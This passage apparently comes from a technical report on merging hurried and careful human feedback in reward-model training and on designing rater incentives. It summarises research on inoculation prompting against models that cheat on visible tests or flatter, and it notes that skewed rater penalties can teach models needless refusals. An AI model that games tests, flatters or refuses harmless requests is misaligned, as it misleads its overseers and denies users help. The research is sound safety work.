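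None of this would show that merged feedback caused the result. A model may ignore stakes because of its earlier training. To test the cause, a developer could borrow the design of the health experiment and train two copies of a model on data that is identical except for 5%. In that 5%, both copies would learn from the same pairs of answers about films, but one would get quick ratings from casual users and the other would get ratings from people who had looked up every claim. The developer would then ask both copies the matched questions about drugs.

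If the copy trained on casual ratings got 10% of the high-stakes drug questions wrong and the other got 6% wrong, the lower standard would appear to have carried over from films to drugs. The developer would need to train several pairs of copies to be sure. The 720 questions measure the accuracy of one copy, but two copies trained on the same data can differ in accuracy by chance.

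## Choosing how to combine feedback from different settings

Casual ratings may lower a model's standard of care, but developers don't have to discard them all. They can merge all the ratings unchanged, filter out those they distrust, give careful ratings more weight, estimate how reliable each source is, include the setting of each rating as an input to the reward model, or train a separate reward model for each setting. These options rest on different assumptions about why ratings disagree, and most require a record of who gave each rating and in what situation.

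Merging the feedback unchanged takes the least effort and keeps every label. It is reasonable if hurried evaluators are only noisier than careful ones and both groups judge similar pairs. It can also work if the stakes are clear from the questions and careful evaluators supply enough of the labels on dangerous questions. The painkiller example, in which careful evaluators supplied 20% of the labels, fits neither case.

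### Filtering and weighting

If the developer keeps only the careful labels on the painkiller question, 82% of them favour the correct answer, and the reward model learns the full 1.5-point lead that the careful group gives that answer. But only 2,000 of the 10,000 labels remain, and questions that only casual users rated have none.

Removing casual ratings only from questions about medicine would limit the loss, but it would miss dangerous requests on other topics, such as one for calm films from someone about to stop taking a sedative. Filtering by agreement with the majority is worse. Most labels on the painkiller question favour the wrong dose, so this filter would remove 82% of the careful labels and keep 77% of the hurried ones.

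Weighting keeps every label but counts careful ones more heavily. If each careful label counts w times, the correct answer wins when its weighted votes exceed half the total:

0.2 × w × 0.82 + 0.8 × 0.23 > 0.5 × (0.2 × w + 0.8).

Solving for w gives

w > (0.8 × 0.27) / (0.2 × 0.32) ≈ 3.4.

Each careful label must therefore count about 3.4 times as much as a hurried one for the correct answer to win. The table shows the results of larger weights with 10,000 labels.

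| Weight of a careful label | Weighted share for the correct answer | Correct answer's lead | Equivalent number of equally weighted labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 35% | −0.6 | 10,000 |
| 3.4 | 50% | 0 | about 7,000 |
| 10 | 65% | 0.6 | about 3,800 |
| Careful labels only | 82% | 1.5 | 2,000 |

The last column divides the square of the summed weights by the sum of the squared weights, a formula from survey statistics. Unequal weights make the result depend on fewer labels, so chance affects it more.

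The right weight depends on numbers that the developer may not know. If only 5% of labels were careful, the threshold would be about 16. With 20% careful labels, it would be about 5 if hurried evaluators chose the correct answer 10% of the time instead of 23%. A single weight for the whole dataset will be too low for some questions and needlessly high for others. It also amplifies the careful group's other preferences, so pharmacists' taste in tone and layout would count 3.4 times as much as other people's.

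### Estimating how reliable each setting is

A weight determines how much a label counts, whereas a reliability factor changes what the model infers from it. In the earlier example, labels from hurried evaluators with a rationality parameter of 0.25 made a lead of 2 points look like 0.5. A model given this parameter recovers the full 2 points. Using the parameter also corrects rankings that were reversed only because hurried and careful evaluators judged different pairs.

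The developer usually has to learn the factor from the data. *Uncertainty Quantification for Large Language Model Reward Learning under Heterogeneous Human Feedback* (Liu, Lu and Sun, 2025) replaces the single rationality parameter with a function s(x), where x describes the evaluator or the circumstances. Like the parameter, s(x) multiplies the gap between two answers' scores.

Finding the best scores is straightforward when s is fixed, and so is finding the best s when the scores are fixed. Finding both at once is harder, because the fit can get stuck. The algorithm therefore alternates between them:

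1. It starts with a guess for the scores and for s.
2. It holds s fixed and adjusts the scores to reduce the errors in its predictions. For the same prediction error, a label with a reliability of 0.25 moves the scores a quarter as far as a label with a reliability of 1.
3. It holds the new scores fixed and adjusts s. If evaluators in some setting pick the higher-scored answer more often than predicted, their reliability goes up.
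4. It repeats the two adjustments until they settle.

The researchers prove that this method converges close to the true values if the first guesses are near enough, and that the remaining squared error shrinks in inverse proportion to the number of comparisons.

The method needs a fixed reference value because its predictions depend only on the product of reliability and score difference. A lead of 2 points with a reliability of 0.5 predicts the same choices as a lead of 1 point with a reliability of 1. Reversing every score and the sign of every reliability also leaves the predictions unchanged, so a developer can't tell from the data alone which group prefers the better answers. Liu, Lu and Sun solve this by requiring one part of s to be known in advance. (The update formulas they print leave this part out, apparently by mistake.) A developer could set the reliability of pharmacists with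 a drug reference at 1, but this assumes that the pharmacists are mostly right, which the comparisons can't test.

Liu, Lu and Sun applied the method to 42,306 comparisons from PRISM, using evaluators' age, education and other personal details as x. Compared with the baseline group, estimated reliability was 0.20 higher for evaluators who were somewhat familiar with language models and 0.08 lower for those unsure whether they had used one directly. These figures measure how closely a group's choices follow the shared scores, so a careful group with unusual tastes would also look unreliable. To estimate the effect of low stakes, x would have to include facts such as whether evaluators had a reference and what they believed their ratings were for.

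One reliability score per person is also too coarse if, for example, a pharmacist judges drugs well and films badly. Liu, Shi and Sun (2024), in *Dual Active Learning for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, give each evaluator a separate reliability for each topic. In their test on PRISM, they sorted evaluators into 14 groups and questions into 22 topics. To set the scale, they fixed every group's reliability in one topic at 1. Fixing a single group's reliability would have been enough, so they also assume that all 14 groups judge that topic equally well.

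Their algorithm then chooses which comparisons to collect and whom to ask. A reward model trained this way picked answers with an average human score of 69.7 out of 100, compared with 68.7 when the researchers chose comparisons and evaluators at random. On an easy set of test comparisons, its accuracy was 90.6%, compared with 79.0% for random selection. Since the methods differed in which data they chose, the results don't show how much the topic-specific reliabilities helped by themselves.

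*Dual Active Learning* also proves that the most reliable evaluator isn't always the most informative. The information in a label on a pair of answers is proportional to β² × p × (1 − p), where β is the evaluator's reliability and p is the chance that they choose the better answer. If the better answer scores 2 points higher, a label from an evaluator with a β of 1 provides 0.105 units of information, while a label from one with a β of 3 provides only 0.022. The second evaluator almost always picks the better answer, so their labels show which answer is better but little about how much better it is. This argument assumes that evaluators' mistakes are random.

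### Evaluators who reward different things

A reliability factor can't turn a hurried evaluator's priorities into a careful one's. Suppose careful evaluators give a correct dose 2 points and polish 0.5, while hurried evaluators give a correct dose 0.3 and polish 1.5. These points give the log-odds of +1.5 and −1.2 in the painkiller example. The table shows the factor needed to convert the careful group's log-odds into the hurried group's.

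| How the answers differ | Careful log-odds | Hurried log-odds | Factor needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| One has the correct dose | 2 | 0.3 | 0.15 |
| One is more polished | 0.5 | 1.5 | 3 |
| One is correct, the other more polished | 1.5 | −1.2 | −0.8 |

No single factor fits all three rows. A small positive factor would limit the damage, much as a low weight does. A negative factor would treat hurried evaluators' choices as evidence for the opposite answer, which would help on the last row but make the model penalise correct doses and good writing on the other two.

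Horter, Markham and colleagues (2026), in *Mitigating Cognitive Bias in RLHF by Altering Rationality*, avoid this problem by estimating the reliability of each choice. An AI judge estimates the chance D that the chosen answer reflects a cognitive bias, and the label's reliability is

β = 1 / (1 + exp(−k × (θ − D))).

The larger of the two experiments used k = 30 and θ = 0.4. With these values, a D of 0.2 gives a reliability of 0.998 and a D of 0.6 gives 0.002, so the method works almost like a filter.

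The researchers built training data from questions with one correct and one biased answer, and made the biased answer win three comparisons out of four. The original model chose the correct answer 42.4% of the time. Training with a fixed β lowered that rate to 1.8%, while training with β adjusted for each choice raised it to 67.6%.

A smaller experiment, with 21 test questions, shows why the adjustment has to depend on the chosen answer. When the researchers based β only on whether the question was likely to mislead people, the trained model was right 9.4% of the time, about the same as with a fixed β (9.9%). When they based it on the chosen answer, the model was right 54.6% of the time. Reducing the weight of all four labels on a question by the same factor still leaves three votes outweighing one. A developer who gave every casual medical rating the same low reliability would face the same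 problem on questions that no careful evaluator had judged.

The method depends on how well its judge detects bias. Accuracy rose by more than 80 percentage points for each of the 21 types of bias that the judge detected over 85% of the time, but by at most one point for the four types on which the judge was close to guessing. Horter and colleagues simulated the biased labels, so real evaluators' mistakes may be harder to detect. On the painkiller question, the judge would have to know the right dose to recognise a bad choice, and a judge that knew the dose could label the pair itself.

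### Telling the reward model about the setting

A reward model can learn different priorities for different settings if the setting is part of its input. Pitis, Xiao and colleagues (2024) tested this in *Improving Context-Aware Preference Modeling for Language Models* with prompts that each had two answers and two contexts, where the better answer depended on the context. For an essay defending pineapple on pizza, one context favoured the answer with nutritional facts and the other the answer about economics.

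The reward model chose the right answer 51.1% of the time without the context, about the same as guessing, and 98.5% of the time with it. An AI model had written the data so that the contexts would be easy to apply, and people agreed with its labels 97% of the time in a sample of 100. Real differences in how carefully people evaluate would be subtler than the contexts in this data.

Stating the context doesn't guarantee that a reward model will use it. Pitis and colleagues instructed models to rate answers at random, which should have produced ratings that matched the original preferences half the time. On one dataset, an ordinary reward model still matched them 80.8% of the time. A version trained on pairs whose preferred answer changes with the context matched them 54.2% of the time, so this training helps.

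If every rating labelled "checked with a reference" concerns drugs and every one labelled "quick rating" concerns films, the model can probably predict the verdicts from the topic and ignore the label. The developer therefore also needs some checked ratings of answers about films and some quick ratings of answers about drugs.

It matters whether the label describes the evaluator's scrutiny or the user's stakes. The developer can ask for scores under "checked with a reference" for any user, but it can't choose whether that user is a patient or a quiz writer, and the user may not say.

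Pitis and colleagues show that when the context is guessed, the error in the predicted gap between two answers is at most the error with the true context plus the difference between the gaps predicted under the true and guessed contexts. If the correct painkiller answer leads by 1.5 points in one context and trails by 1.2 in the other, a wrong guess can add 2.7 points to the error. A wrong guess adds nothing for two film suggestions whose predicted gap is the same in both contexts. By scoring answers under both contexts, a developer can find the questions where the stakes matter and have the assistant ask the user about the stakes.

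Past behaviour can help with the guess. With five invented user profiles, accuracy averaged 52.8% without a profile, 76.2% with one inferred from 32 earlier choices, and 80.3% with the true one. A patient asking a first question has no such history. The developer could instead average the scores over the possible contexts, weighted by how likely each is. That would protect the patient in the quiz example only if the scores reflected the size of the harm, which votes alone don't measure. Using the careful standard by default is simpler, but it means needless checking for quiz writers.

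### Allowing the shortcut during training

*Inoculation prompting* builds that default into training. The developer adds an instruction to the training prompts asking for the bad habit found in the training answers, then leaves the instruction out when people use the model. Ideally, the model learns to associate the habit with the instruction and behaves well without it. Wichers, Ebtekar and colleagues (2025) and Tan and colleagues (2025) developed the method for models that learn by imitating example answers, in separate papers both titled *Inoculation Prompting*.

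In one experiment, Wichers and colleagues trained a model on programs that passed the one test shown in the prompt but failed others. When the training prompts explicitly asked for such programs, the trained model cheated less and wrote more correct programs than a model trained without the request. With two of the four instructions they tried, it did better than before training, although every training example was a cheat. It could still learn from them the syntax of the programming language and how to follow instructions.

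The wording of the instruction matters a great deal. In a test of flattery, "Behave as if the above solution is correct" worked, but replacing "Behave" with "Respond" made it much less effective. The best instructions were generally those that most strongly produced the bad habit before training, so a developer can screen candidates without training a model on each one.

Developers could pair casual film ratings with an instruction saying that the reader cares only whether the answer is pleasant to read. This extension is untested, since both 2025 papers studied supervised fine-tuning on example answers. Wichers and colleagues left reinforcement learning for later work.

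If every training example carries the instruction, the model gets no examples of good behaviour without it, and the bad habit can reappear under ordinary prompts. In *Don't Inoculate Everything*, Dymkiewicz, Farrelly and colleagues (2026) addressed this with a small set of clean examples, which resembles the position of a developer with a few careful labels and many casual ones. The clean examples were 5% of the data, but the researchers gave them varied ordinary prompts and repeated them until they made up 25% of training. All the other examples carried the instruction.

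They tested the method on six combinations of wanted and unwanted behaviour, including helpful decision support mixed with dangerous medical advice. In all six, models trained with the method showed the unwanted behaviour less often under ordinary prompts than models trained with standard inoculation, and on average they kept more of the wanted behaviour. Training on a full set of clean examples, 20 times as many as the method used, reduced the unwanted behaviour further.

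Mistakenly putting flawed examples in the clean set substantially increased the unwanted behaviour, while mistakenly leaving clean examples among the rest did little harm. A developer should therefore treat a label as careful only when there is good evidence that it is, even if few labels qualify. Repeating the clean examples helped even when they made up only 1% of the data.

The model can still show the bad habit when someone asks for it. If the training instruction said that a quick, pleasant answer was enough, a patient who wrote something similar might get an answer written to the hurried standard. Dymkiewicz and colleagues reduced this risk by tying the habit to a secret password as well as the instruction, so that a developer could delete the password from users' messages before they reached the model. *Inoculation Adapters* (2026) replaces the instruction with a removable set of weights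 that already produces the bad habit. The basic version suppressed the habit strongly but kept less of the wanted behaviour than inoculation prompting did.

### Separate reward models

A developer who knows the source of each label can train one reward model on careful labels and another on casual ones, much as Meta did with its Love reactions. The number of labels from each source then no longer decides the result. If the careful model favours the correct painkiller answer by 1.5 points and the casual model favours the wrong one by 1.2, the correct answer wins whenever the careful model's weight v satisfies

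1.5 × v − 1.2 × (1 − v) > 0, or v > 0.44.

Equal weights would therefore be enough even if only a tiny share of the labels were careful, as long as there were enough careful ones to train a good model. The developer can also change the weights later without retraining the reward models.

Choosing the weights takes judgment, because the two sets of scores may not be on the same scale. If hurried evaluators give noisy feedback, their reward model learns smaller gaps between the scores of different responses, so with equal weights it has less influence than the other model.

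A model trained on a narrow set of labels may also be useless for other kinds of judgment. The harmlessness model in Siththaranjan and colleagues' experiment was no better than chance at picking the more helpful of two answers. A reward model trained only on pharmacists' ratings could be just as bad at rating answers about films. Training and storing several models also costs more than training and storing one.

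### When nobody recorded the setting

Older datasets may contain only questions, answers and labels. Suppose 75% of the labels on a pair of answers favour answer A. Every evaluator might choose A with a probability of 75%, which gives A an average lead of 1.10 points. Or half the evaluators might choose A with a probability of 95% and the other half with a probability of 55%, which gives A an average lead of 1.57 points. Anonymous labels on this pair look the same in both cases.

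Shirali, Nasr-Esfahany and colleagues (2025) prove in *Direct Alignment with Heterogeneous Preferences* that if evaluators belong to at least two types with different preferences, no method can always recover the ranking of answers by average value from anonymous comparisons, however many comparisons it has. This extends an earlier impossibility result, which assumed that evaluators always pick the answer they value more, to evaluators who choose with some randomness.

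It helps to know which labels came from the same person. If people judged the pair above twice, the chance of choosing A both times would be 56.25% in the uniform population and 60.25% in the divided one. In practice, each person can judge different pairs, and a model can learn how their choices are correlated. Shirali and colleagues use these correlations to estimate how much evaluators differ and to approximately correct direct preference optimization. A developer could collect the necessary data by giving each rater a random identifier, without recording names or personal details.

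With a panel containing every type of evaluator, the average can be recovered exactly in theory. Suppose two evaluators give A leads of d₁ and d₂. The odds that they both choose A rather than both choosing B are

exp(d₁) × exp(d₂) = exp(d₁ + d₂),

so half the log-odds of their unanimous verdicts is the average lead. In the quiz example, a panel of four quiz writers and one patient would put the polished answer's total lead at 4 − 98 = −94, which gives the same average of −18.8 as before.

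But if these evaluators chose according to the Bradley–Terry formula, they would agree on only about 0.5% of such pairs. When they did agree, they would almost always choose the plain answer, so a realistic dataset would show which answer was better but not by how much. Shirali and colleagues prove that, with more than three types of evaluator, any method that trains the assistant directly and reliably finds the best one must discard every comparison on which the panel disagrees. Training a reward model for each type and averaging their scores uses all the data, but costs more.

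The average is also the wrong target when one group is mistaken. On the painkiller question, a careful evaluator's lead is 1.5 and a hurried evaluator's is −1.2. Their average is (1.5 − 1.2) / 2 = 0.15, but the developer wants the careful evaluator's 1.5. An average makes more sense for patients and quiz writers, who are each right about their own needs.

Without any information about the evaluators, a developer can still look for signs of disagreement. Siththaranjan and colleagues developed *distributional preference learning*, in which a reward model gives each answer a range of possible scores instead of one. In the simpler version, the model outputs a mean μ and a standard deviation σ, and the chance of preferring A to B is

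Φ((μ(A) − μ(B)) / √(σ(A)² + σ(B)²)),

where Φ(z) is the chance that a standard normal variable falls below z. Training adjusts the means and spreads to fit the choices. Another version gives a probability to each of several fixed scores, which can represent two separate peaks.

The developer can then choose cautiously by ranking answers on a score near the bottom of their likely range. If an answer's score is normally distributed with mean μ and standard deviation σ, it has a 1% chance of falling below μ − 2.33σ. This cutoff is −0.73 for an answer with a mean of 1.6 and a standard deviation of 1. It is 0.30 for an answer with a mean of 1 and a standard deviation of 0.3, so the second answer ranks higher despite its lower mean.

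The researchers tested this on the merged helpfulness and harmlessness labels, without telling the models which kind each label was. The table shows how often each method chose the harmful answer to a jailbreak prompt, and how often it matched people's judgments of helpfulness.

| Method | Preferred the harmful answer | Agreement on helpfulness |
|---|---|---|
| Single score | 25.1% | 68.2% |
| Mean and spread, ranked by mean | 30.5% | 68.4% |
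| Mean and spread, ranked cautiously | 20.3% | 66.4% |
| Several fixed scores, ranked by mean | 32.1% | 66.2% |
| Several fixed scores, ranked cautiously | 13.4% | 66.2% |

Models that learned a spread of scores did slightly worse on jailbreaks than the single-score model until the researchers also ranked answers cautiously. The best version then preferred the harmful answer about half as often as the single-score model, but its agreement on helpfulness was two points lower. It still did much worse on jailbreaks than the model trained only on harmlessness labels.

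The spread can also show that a dataset contains hidden context. Siththaranjan and colleagues calculated the share of variation in scores that the questions and answers explained. In the simpler version, that share was 0.89 for helpfulness labels and 0.77 for harmlessness labels, but only 0.53 for the two merged. A developer could look for a similar drop after adding casual ratings to careful ones.

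A wide spread shows that evaluators disagree, but not which of them are right. Some people may love a film suggestion that others hate, and cautious ranking would needlessly replace it with a blander one. A narrow spread can still be unsafe, because if hurried evaluators nearly all prefer the wrong dose, that dose would get a high score with little spread.

The size of the spread also depends on distributional preference learning's assumption that the scores of two answers are independent draws, although one person usually judges both. Shirali and colleagues prove that when comparisons are anonymous, standard estimation methods can't reliably recover how much evaluators differ.

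Being cautious because evaluators disagree is different from being cautious because there is too little data. Liu, Lu and Sun addressed the lack of data by ranking answers by the lower end of a confidence interval for their scores. This selected better answers in 17 of 20 comparisons, according to a separate reward model. More labels would narrow such an interval, but they wouldn't remove a disagreement between patients and quiz writers.

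### Choosing between the options

The choice depends on whether hurried evaluators lean towards worse answers, whether anyone recorded the setting, and whether the user's stakes will be visible when people use the model. To check the first, the developer can ask experts with references to judge a sample of the hurried batch again, then group the pairs by how the answers differ. If hurried evaluators chose the better answer only 23 times in 100 when the worse one was more polished, chance would be an unlikely explanation. Grouping the pairs matters because the evaluators' accuracy over the whole batch could still be well above 50%.

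| Do hurried evaluators lean towards worse answers? | Setting recorded? | Stakes visible in use? | Suggested approach |
|---|---|---|---|
| No | Yes | Either | Merge, with a reliability factor for each setting |
| No | No | Either | Merge unchanged, and add direct comparisons where they are missing |
| Yes | Yes | Yes | Label the setting or train separate reward models, and use the careful standard when stakes are high |
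| Yes | Yes | No | Filter out hurried labels where errors could do harm, or label them and use the careful standard by default |
| Yes | No | Yes | Collect new careful labels for high-stakes questions and leave the old ones out |
| Yes | No | No | Learn a spread of scores, choose cautiously where it is wide, and collect new careful labels |

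## Getting careful feedback where errors cost most

Reweighting can't supply judgments that nobody made. If no careful evaluator has looked at a question about a blood thinner, giving careful labels ten times the weight changes nothing for that question, and filtering out hurried labels leaves it with none. The developer then has to collect new feedback. Careful feedback is expensive, so the developer must decide which questions deserve it and how to get evaluators to take the care it is paying for.

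### Spending a fixed budget

Suppose hurried raters have judged 10,000 pairs of answers, and the developer can afford to have experts check 1,000 of the verdicts. An expert with a reference corrects 80% of the wrong verdicts they check. The table uses invented figures for how often hurried verdicts are wrong and how much harm each wrong one does through the trained model. A check is worth q × d × L, as in the checking rule.

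| Subject | Pairs | Wrong verdicts | Loss from each | Value of a check | Checks, spread evenly | Checks, targeted |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Films | 6,000 | 20% | $1 | $0.16 | 600 | 0 |
| Recipes | 2,500 | 10% | $10 | $0.80 | 250 | 0 |
| Common drugs | 1,000 | 1% | $1,000 | $8 | 100 | 500 |
| Rare drugs | 500 | 20% | $1,000 | $160 | 50 | 500 |

Targeting the checks prevents $84,000 of harm, compared with about $9,100 if they are spread evenly. Sorting by stakes alone, with the experts checking drug questions at random, would prevent about $58,700. An error causes the same loss in both groups of drug questions, but raters rarely get the common drugs wrong, so a check there is worth a twentieth as much.

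A second expert review of one verdict can also be worth more than a first review of another. After one expert finds nothing wrong with a verdict on a rare drug, the chance of an error is still about 4.8%. A second review would add about $38 of value if the two experts' mistakes were independent, compared with $8 for a first review of a verdict on a common drug.

The developer should have experts check some random pairs from every subject, because the error rates in the table are estimates. If experts never check films, they won't find out if the estimate for films is wrong. Checking 50 random pairs from each subject would move 100 checks from common drugs to films and recipes. That would lower the harm prevented by only about $750, or less than 1%.

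Experts should judge these pairs without seeing the hurried verdicts. Each pair then has one hurried and one careful judgment, so harder questions in one group can't explain any differences. Fifty pairs give only a rough estimate of the error rate. If the true rate is 20%, the 95% margin is about 11 percentage points either way, and finding no errors would still be compatible with a rate of nearly 6%.

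Concentrating careful labels on one topic also changes what the reward model learns. In the painkiller example, careful evaluators had to supply more than 46% of the labels for the reward model to prefer the correct answer. If 2,000 of 10,000 labels are careful and the developer spreads them evenly, they make up 20% of the labels on every topic, which is too few. But if 2,500 of the 10,000 labels concern medicine and the developer uses all the careful ones there, they make up 80% of the medical labels, which is more than enough.

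### Making evaluators explain their judgments

Paying for expert time doesn't guarantee that the experts will check. One way to encourage checking is to make them *accountable*, so that they expect to have to explain their decisions. In a flight simulation, Skitka, Mosier and Burdick (2000) found that students made fewer omission and commission errors when they were accountable for their overall performance or the accuracy of their decisions. Accountability for other parts of the task, such as tracking a target, did not have this effect. So a developer who questions raters mainly about their speed should not expect them to check more.

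*Does Accountability and an Automation Decision Aid's Reliability Affect Human Performance* describes another experiment, in which 52 students identified targets in a simulated combat task using an automated aid that was right 60% or 80% of the time. Students with the less reliable aid made more errors, but this difference disappeared among those whom the researchers held accountable.

Accountability has worked less well in some studies of more realistic tasks. When Mosier, Skitka and colleagues imposed accountability on professional pilots in a simulated cockpit, it made no significant difference to their performance. Pilots who said they felt accountable did check more and make fewer errors, but the researchers noticed this only afterwards, and careful pilots may be more likely to feel accountable.

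In *Check the box!*, Kupfer, Prassl and colleagues (2023) asked people to choose job applicants with the help of an AI-based dashboard. Some participants read that they were responsible for the decision, some read that the system could make errors, and the rest received only general information. Reading about errors led people to check the applicants' data more thoroughly, but reading that they were responsible did not. People who checked more also tended to choose more suitable applicants.

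The difference between responsibility and accountability may explain part of this. *Can Accountability be Instilled, in the Absence of an Authority Figure* (Wilkins, 2019) describes responsibility as an obligation and accountability as being prepared to explain what one did. Someone can accept an obligation without expecting questions about it. The distinction doesn't explain the result for the pilots, who may already have felt accountable because of their profession.

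According to a 1999 review by Lerner and Tetlock that Wilkins cites, accountability usually helps most when people learn of it before they decide and don't know who the audience will be. Wilkins also mentions an experiment in which some people shifted their views when they expected to justify them to someone who disagreed. A rater who knows that the reviewer likes short answers might likewise start choosing them. A developer could tell pharmacists at the start that they will have to explain a few randomly chosen verdicts, without saying to whom. The developer might have to repeat this, since Wilkins notes that nobody knows how long the effect lasts.

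### Telling evaluators what is at stake

If every rater were told that a patient's life may depend on each label, the warning would be false for most labels, and raters who found out would have less reason to believe a true warning later. Raters could also no longer tell which items deserve the most care.

False warnings could also distort the verdicts. A rater who fears blame for missing a danger may choose the answer with more warnings, even when the other is more useful. Suppose the developer deducts $5 for approving a dangerous answer and nothing for rejecting a sound one. A rater who cares only about money would then reject any answer that had any chance of being dangerous. Training on such verdicts would teach the model to add needless warnings and refuse harmless requests.

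Developers often know that a model will answer patients' questions, so they can avoid the deception by telling raters this when asking them to judge answers about drugs. To discourage raters from rejecting answers just to be safe, developers can penalise wrong rejections as well as wrong approvals, and plant sound answers among the dangerous ones. If raters lose $5 for approving a dangerous answer and $1 for rejecting a sound one, rejecting an answer costs them less on average only when the chance that it is dangerous exceeds one in six.

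The truth may not motivate raters much, though, because each verdict is only one of many thousands. Asking for explanations or paying for accuracy may therefore work better than describing distant patients. Planted errors also require some secrecy, but a developer can tell raters that the work contains tests without revealing which items are tests.

### Answering before seeing the AI's answer

Designers can also change the task so that people must think before accepting an answer. *An Experimental Comparison of Cognitive Forcing Functions for Execution Plans* (2026) traces such *cognitive forcing* to medicine and aviation, where it includes checklists and pauses to consider another diagnosis.

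Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos tested three ways of presenting an AI's suggestions in *To Trust or to Think* (2021). Participants either made their own decision before seeing the suggestion, waited for it, or had to request it. They looked at pictures of meals and chose which ingredient to replace to reduce carbohydrates, and what to replace it with. A simulated AI gave wrong advice on a quarter of the questions. The researchers analysed results from 199 people. The table shows how well they identified the ingredient to replace.

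| | No AI | AI with an explanation | AI with forcing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Followed the AI when it was wrong | – | 64% | 48% |
| Right when the AI was wrong | 49% | 8% | 27% |
| Right over all questions | 42% | 56% | 57% |

Forcing more than tripled the share of correct choices when the AI was wrong, but people answered those questions correctly even more often without AI. Overall accuracy hardly changed. These averages imply that accuracy when the AI was right fell from roughly 72% to 67%, which offset most of the gain. Forcing is therefore most useful when accepting a wrong answer does much more harm than rejecting a right one, as with drug doses.

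People found the forcing designs more complex, and they tended to prefer and trust the designs with which they made more mistakes, so raters' satisfaction is a poor guide to which interface to use. Forcing also helped some people more than others. When the AI was wrong, 11% of people who enjoy demanding thinking chose both the best ingredient to replace and the best substitute if they used a forcing design, compared with 2% without one. Among the others, the share rose from 3% to 6%, which could be chance. Both groups clearly improved at the easier step of finding the ingredient to replace.

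Later results are mixed. *AI Watchdog* (2026) cites a study of 373 people assessing the risk of violence by psychiatric patients, in which three forcing methods failed to reduce bias from AI recommendations. *Cognitive Forcing for Better Decision-Making* tested a milder method that showed people only part of an explanation, so they had to work out the rest. This reduced overreliance in experiments on finding the shortest path (264 people) and correcting text (210 people). But *AI Watchdog* notes that partial solutions have worked less well than complete ones.

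People who form their own answer first can still be misled by bad advice. In *Time Pressure Increases Automation Reliance in a Face Matching Task*, people judged pairs of faces before and after seeing a facial recognition system's answer. When the system was wrong, their accuracy fell by 31% under low time pressure and by about 45% under medium and high pressure. The differences between pressure levels were not statistically significant, and the system made only two errors at each level. But at every level, most people failed to overrule the system when it was wrong.

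Committing to an answer first can also make people cling to a mistake. Joaquin (2023) studied financial decisions in which people tend to give new information too little weight. Participants showed less of this bias when they received algorithmic advice before deciding than when they received it after giving an initial answer.

In a preference comparison, a pharmacist could look up the dose and write it down before seeing the two answers. If an answer gave a different dose, the pharmacist would then recheck the reference before reaching a verdict. This adds time to each question, so the developer should reserve it for questions where a check is most valuable. It works only when evaluators can find the answer themselves, so it wouldn't help a film fan compare two movie suggestions, since there is no correct one to look up.

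### Paying for quality

In the experiments on monetary stakes, higher bonuses made people work harder but didn't always make them more accurate. How a bonus depends on quality also matters. In *How Humans Help LLMs*, Liu, Wang and colleagues compare a single bonus for passing a quality threshold with pay that rises steadily with measured quality. They assume the company can't see how careful a rater is and has to estimate it from a limited number of test items.

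For example, a rater who answers 100 test items might earn either $100 for getting at least 80 right or $1 for each right answer. The table shows how much more the rater can expect to earn by becoming more accurate.

| Improvement in accuracy | Single $100 bonus | $1 per right answer |
|---|---|---|
| 60% to 65% | about $0.08 | $5 |
| 80% to 85% | about $37 | $5 |
| 90% to 95% | about $0.08 | $5 |

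The single bonus gives raters a strong incentive near the threshold of 80 but almost none elsewhere, because a weak rater is unlikely to reach it and a good one is almost sure to reach it without further effort. If pay instead rises steadily with performance, every point of improvement earns the same amount.

A single bonus also exposes raters to more risk. A rater with 85% accuracy has about a 7% chance of falling short through bad luck and losing the whole $100. Under steady pay, bad luck would usually cost that rater only a few dollars. Most people dislike such risks, so the company has to offer more money to make the job attractive. It could lower the threshold until good raters almost never missed the bonus, but then they would have little reason to stay that careful.

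Liu, Wang and colleagues compare each scheme with an ideal in which the company can see quality directly. With n test items, the company's shortfall from this ideal shrinks in proportion to 1/n under steady pay, but only to 1/√(n log n) under a single bonus. Going from 100 to 400 items cuts the shortfall to a quarter of its size under steady pay and to about 44% under a single bonus, which would need roughly 1,060 items to reach a quarter. These rates apply to large numbers of items and don't by themselves show which scheme is better with only a few.

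Clear test items also measure a rater's care better than ambiguous ones. Suppose a rater is careful with 90% of items. By the paper's formula, an item on which careful people agree with the expert 99% of the time gives about 14 times as much information about the rater's care as one on which they agree 75% of the time. Under steady pay, 100 clear items would therefore be about as useful as 1,400 ambiguous ones. Clear items still have to require the kind of checking the developer wants.

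The advantage of steady pay depends on whether raters can adjust their care gradually. Frick and colleagues found earlier that a single bonus approaches the ideal much faster when people choose among a few fixed levels of effort. Looking up one dose is close to a yes-or-no choice, but a rater with hundreds of items can look up any share of them. If raters don't mind risk at all, a suitable form of steady pay reaches the ideal with any number of test items.

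These results come from mathematics and simulations. Liu, Wang and colleagues did not test whether real raters respond this way. They suggest paying raters for agreeing with their own earlier choices, but that would also reward someone who always picks the longer answer. For drug questions, it would be safer to pay raters for catching planted errors and approving sound answers.

### Shorter sessions and immediate feedback

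Even well-paid raters get tired. *Predicting Return-to-Manual Performance in Lower- and Higher-Degree Automation* examined how well people resolved conflicts that an automated system had missed. People were 1.40 times less likely to resolve such a conflict for each point their fatigue rose above their own usual level, and 1.75 times less likely for each point their workload did. Because the study compared people with themselves, the result can't be explained by tired participants being worse at the task in general. But difficult moments could have caused both the fatigue and the misses, and the comparison doesn't show how much a shorter session would help.

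Anthropic's testers also refused fewer dangerous commands later in a session, which is another reason to try shorter sessions. A developer could randomly assign pharmacists to sessions of 30 or 90 minutes and compare how many planted errors each group catches. It could also put the most dangerous questions near the start, as long as it varied their position enough to measure the decline.

Immediate feedback may help raters stay alert. When a rater misses a planted overdose, the software can show the wrong number beside the correct entry in the drug reference. The rater learns what to look for and sees that errors still occur. Kupfer and colleagues cite experiments on process control in which people who experienced a system's errors during training later relied on it less. Feedback and rewards also helped people in Shaw and Nave's experiment. Even then, as Shimabukuro (2026) points out, their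 accuracy was 44 percentage points higher when the chatbot was right than when it was wrong.

If raters get feedback only on the errors they miss, they could start rejecting too much, so the developer should also tell them when they have rejected a sound answer. To measure progress, the developer needs a separate set of planted errors on which raters get no feedback. Otherwise, raters' scores might improve only because they have learned to recognise the planted items.

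### AI assistants for evaluators

An AI assistant could highlight a suspicious dose before a pharmacist starts reading. This saves time when the assistant notices the error, but it may make the pharmacist less watchful for errors the assistant misses. In *Automation*, Skitka measured this trade-off with 80 students in a simulated flight task. Half had an aid that announced events and recommended responses. Out of 100 events, the aid failed to announce six and gave wrong directions for another six.

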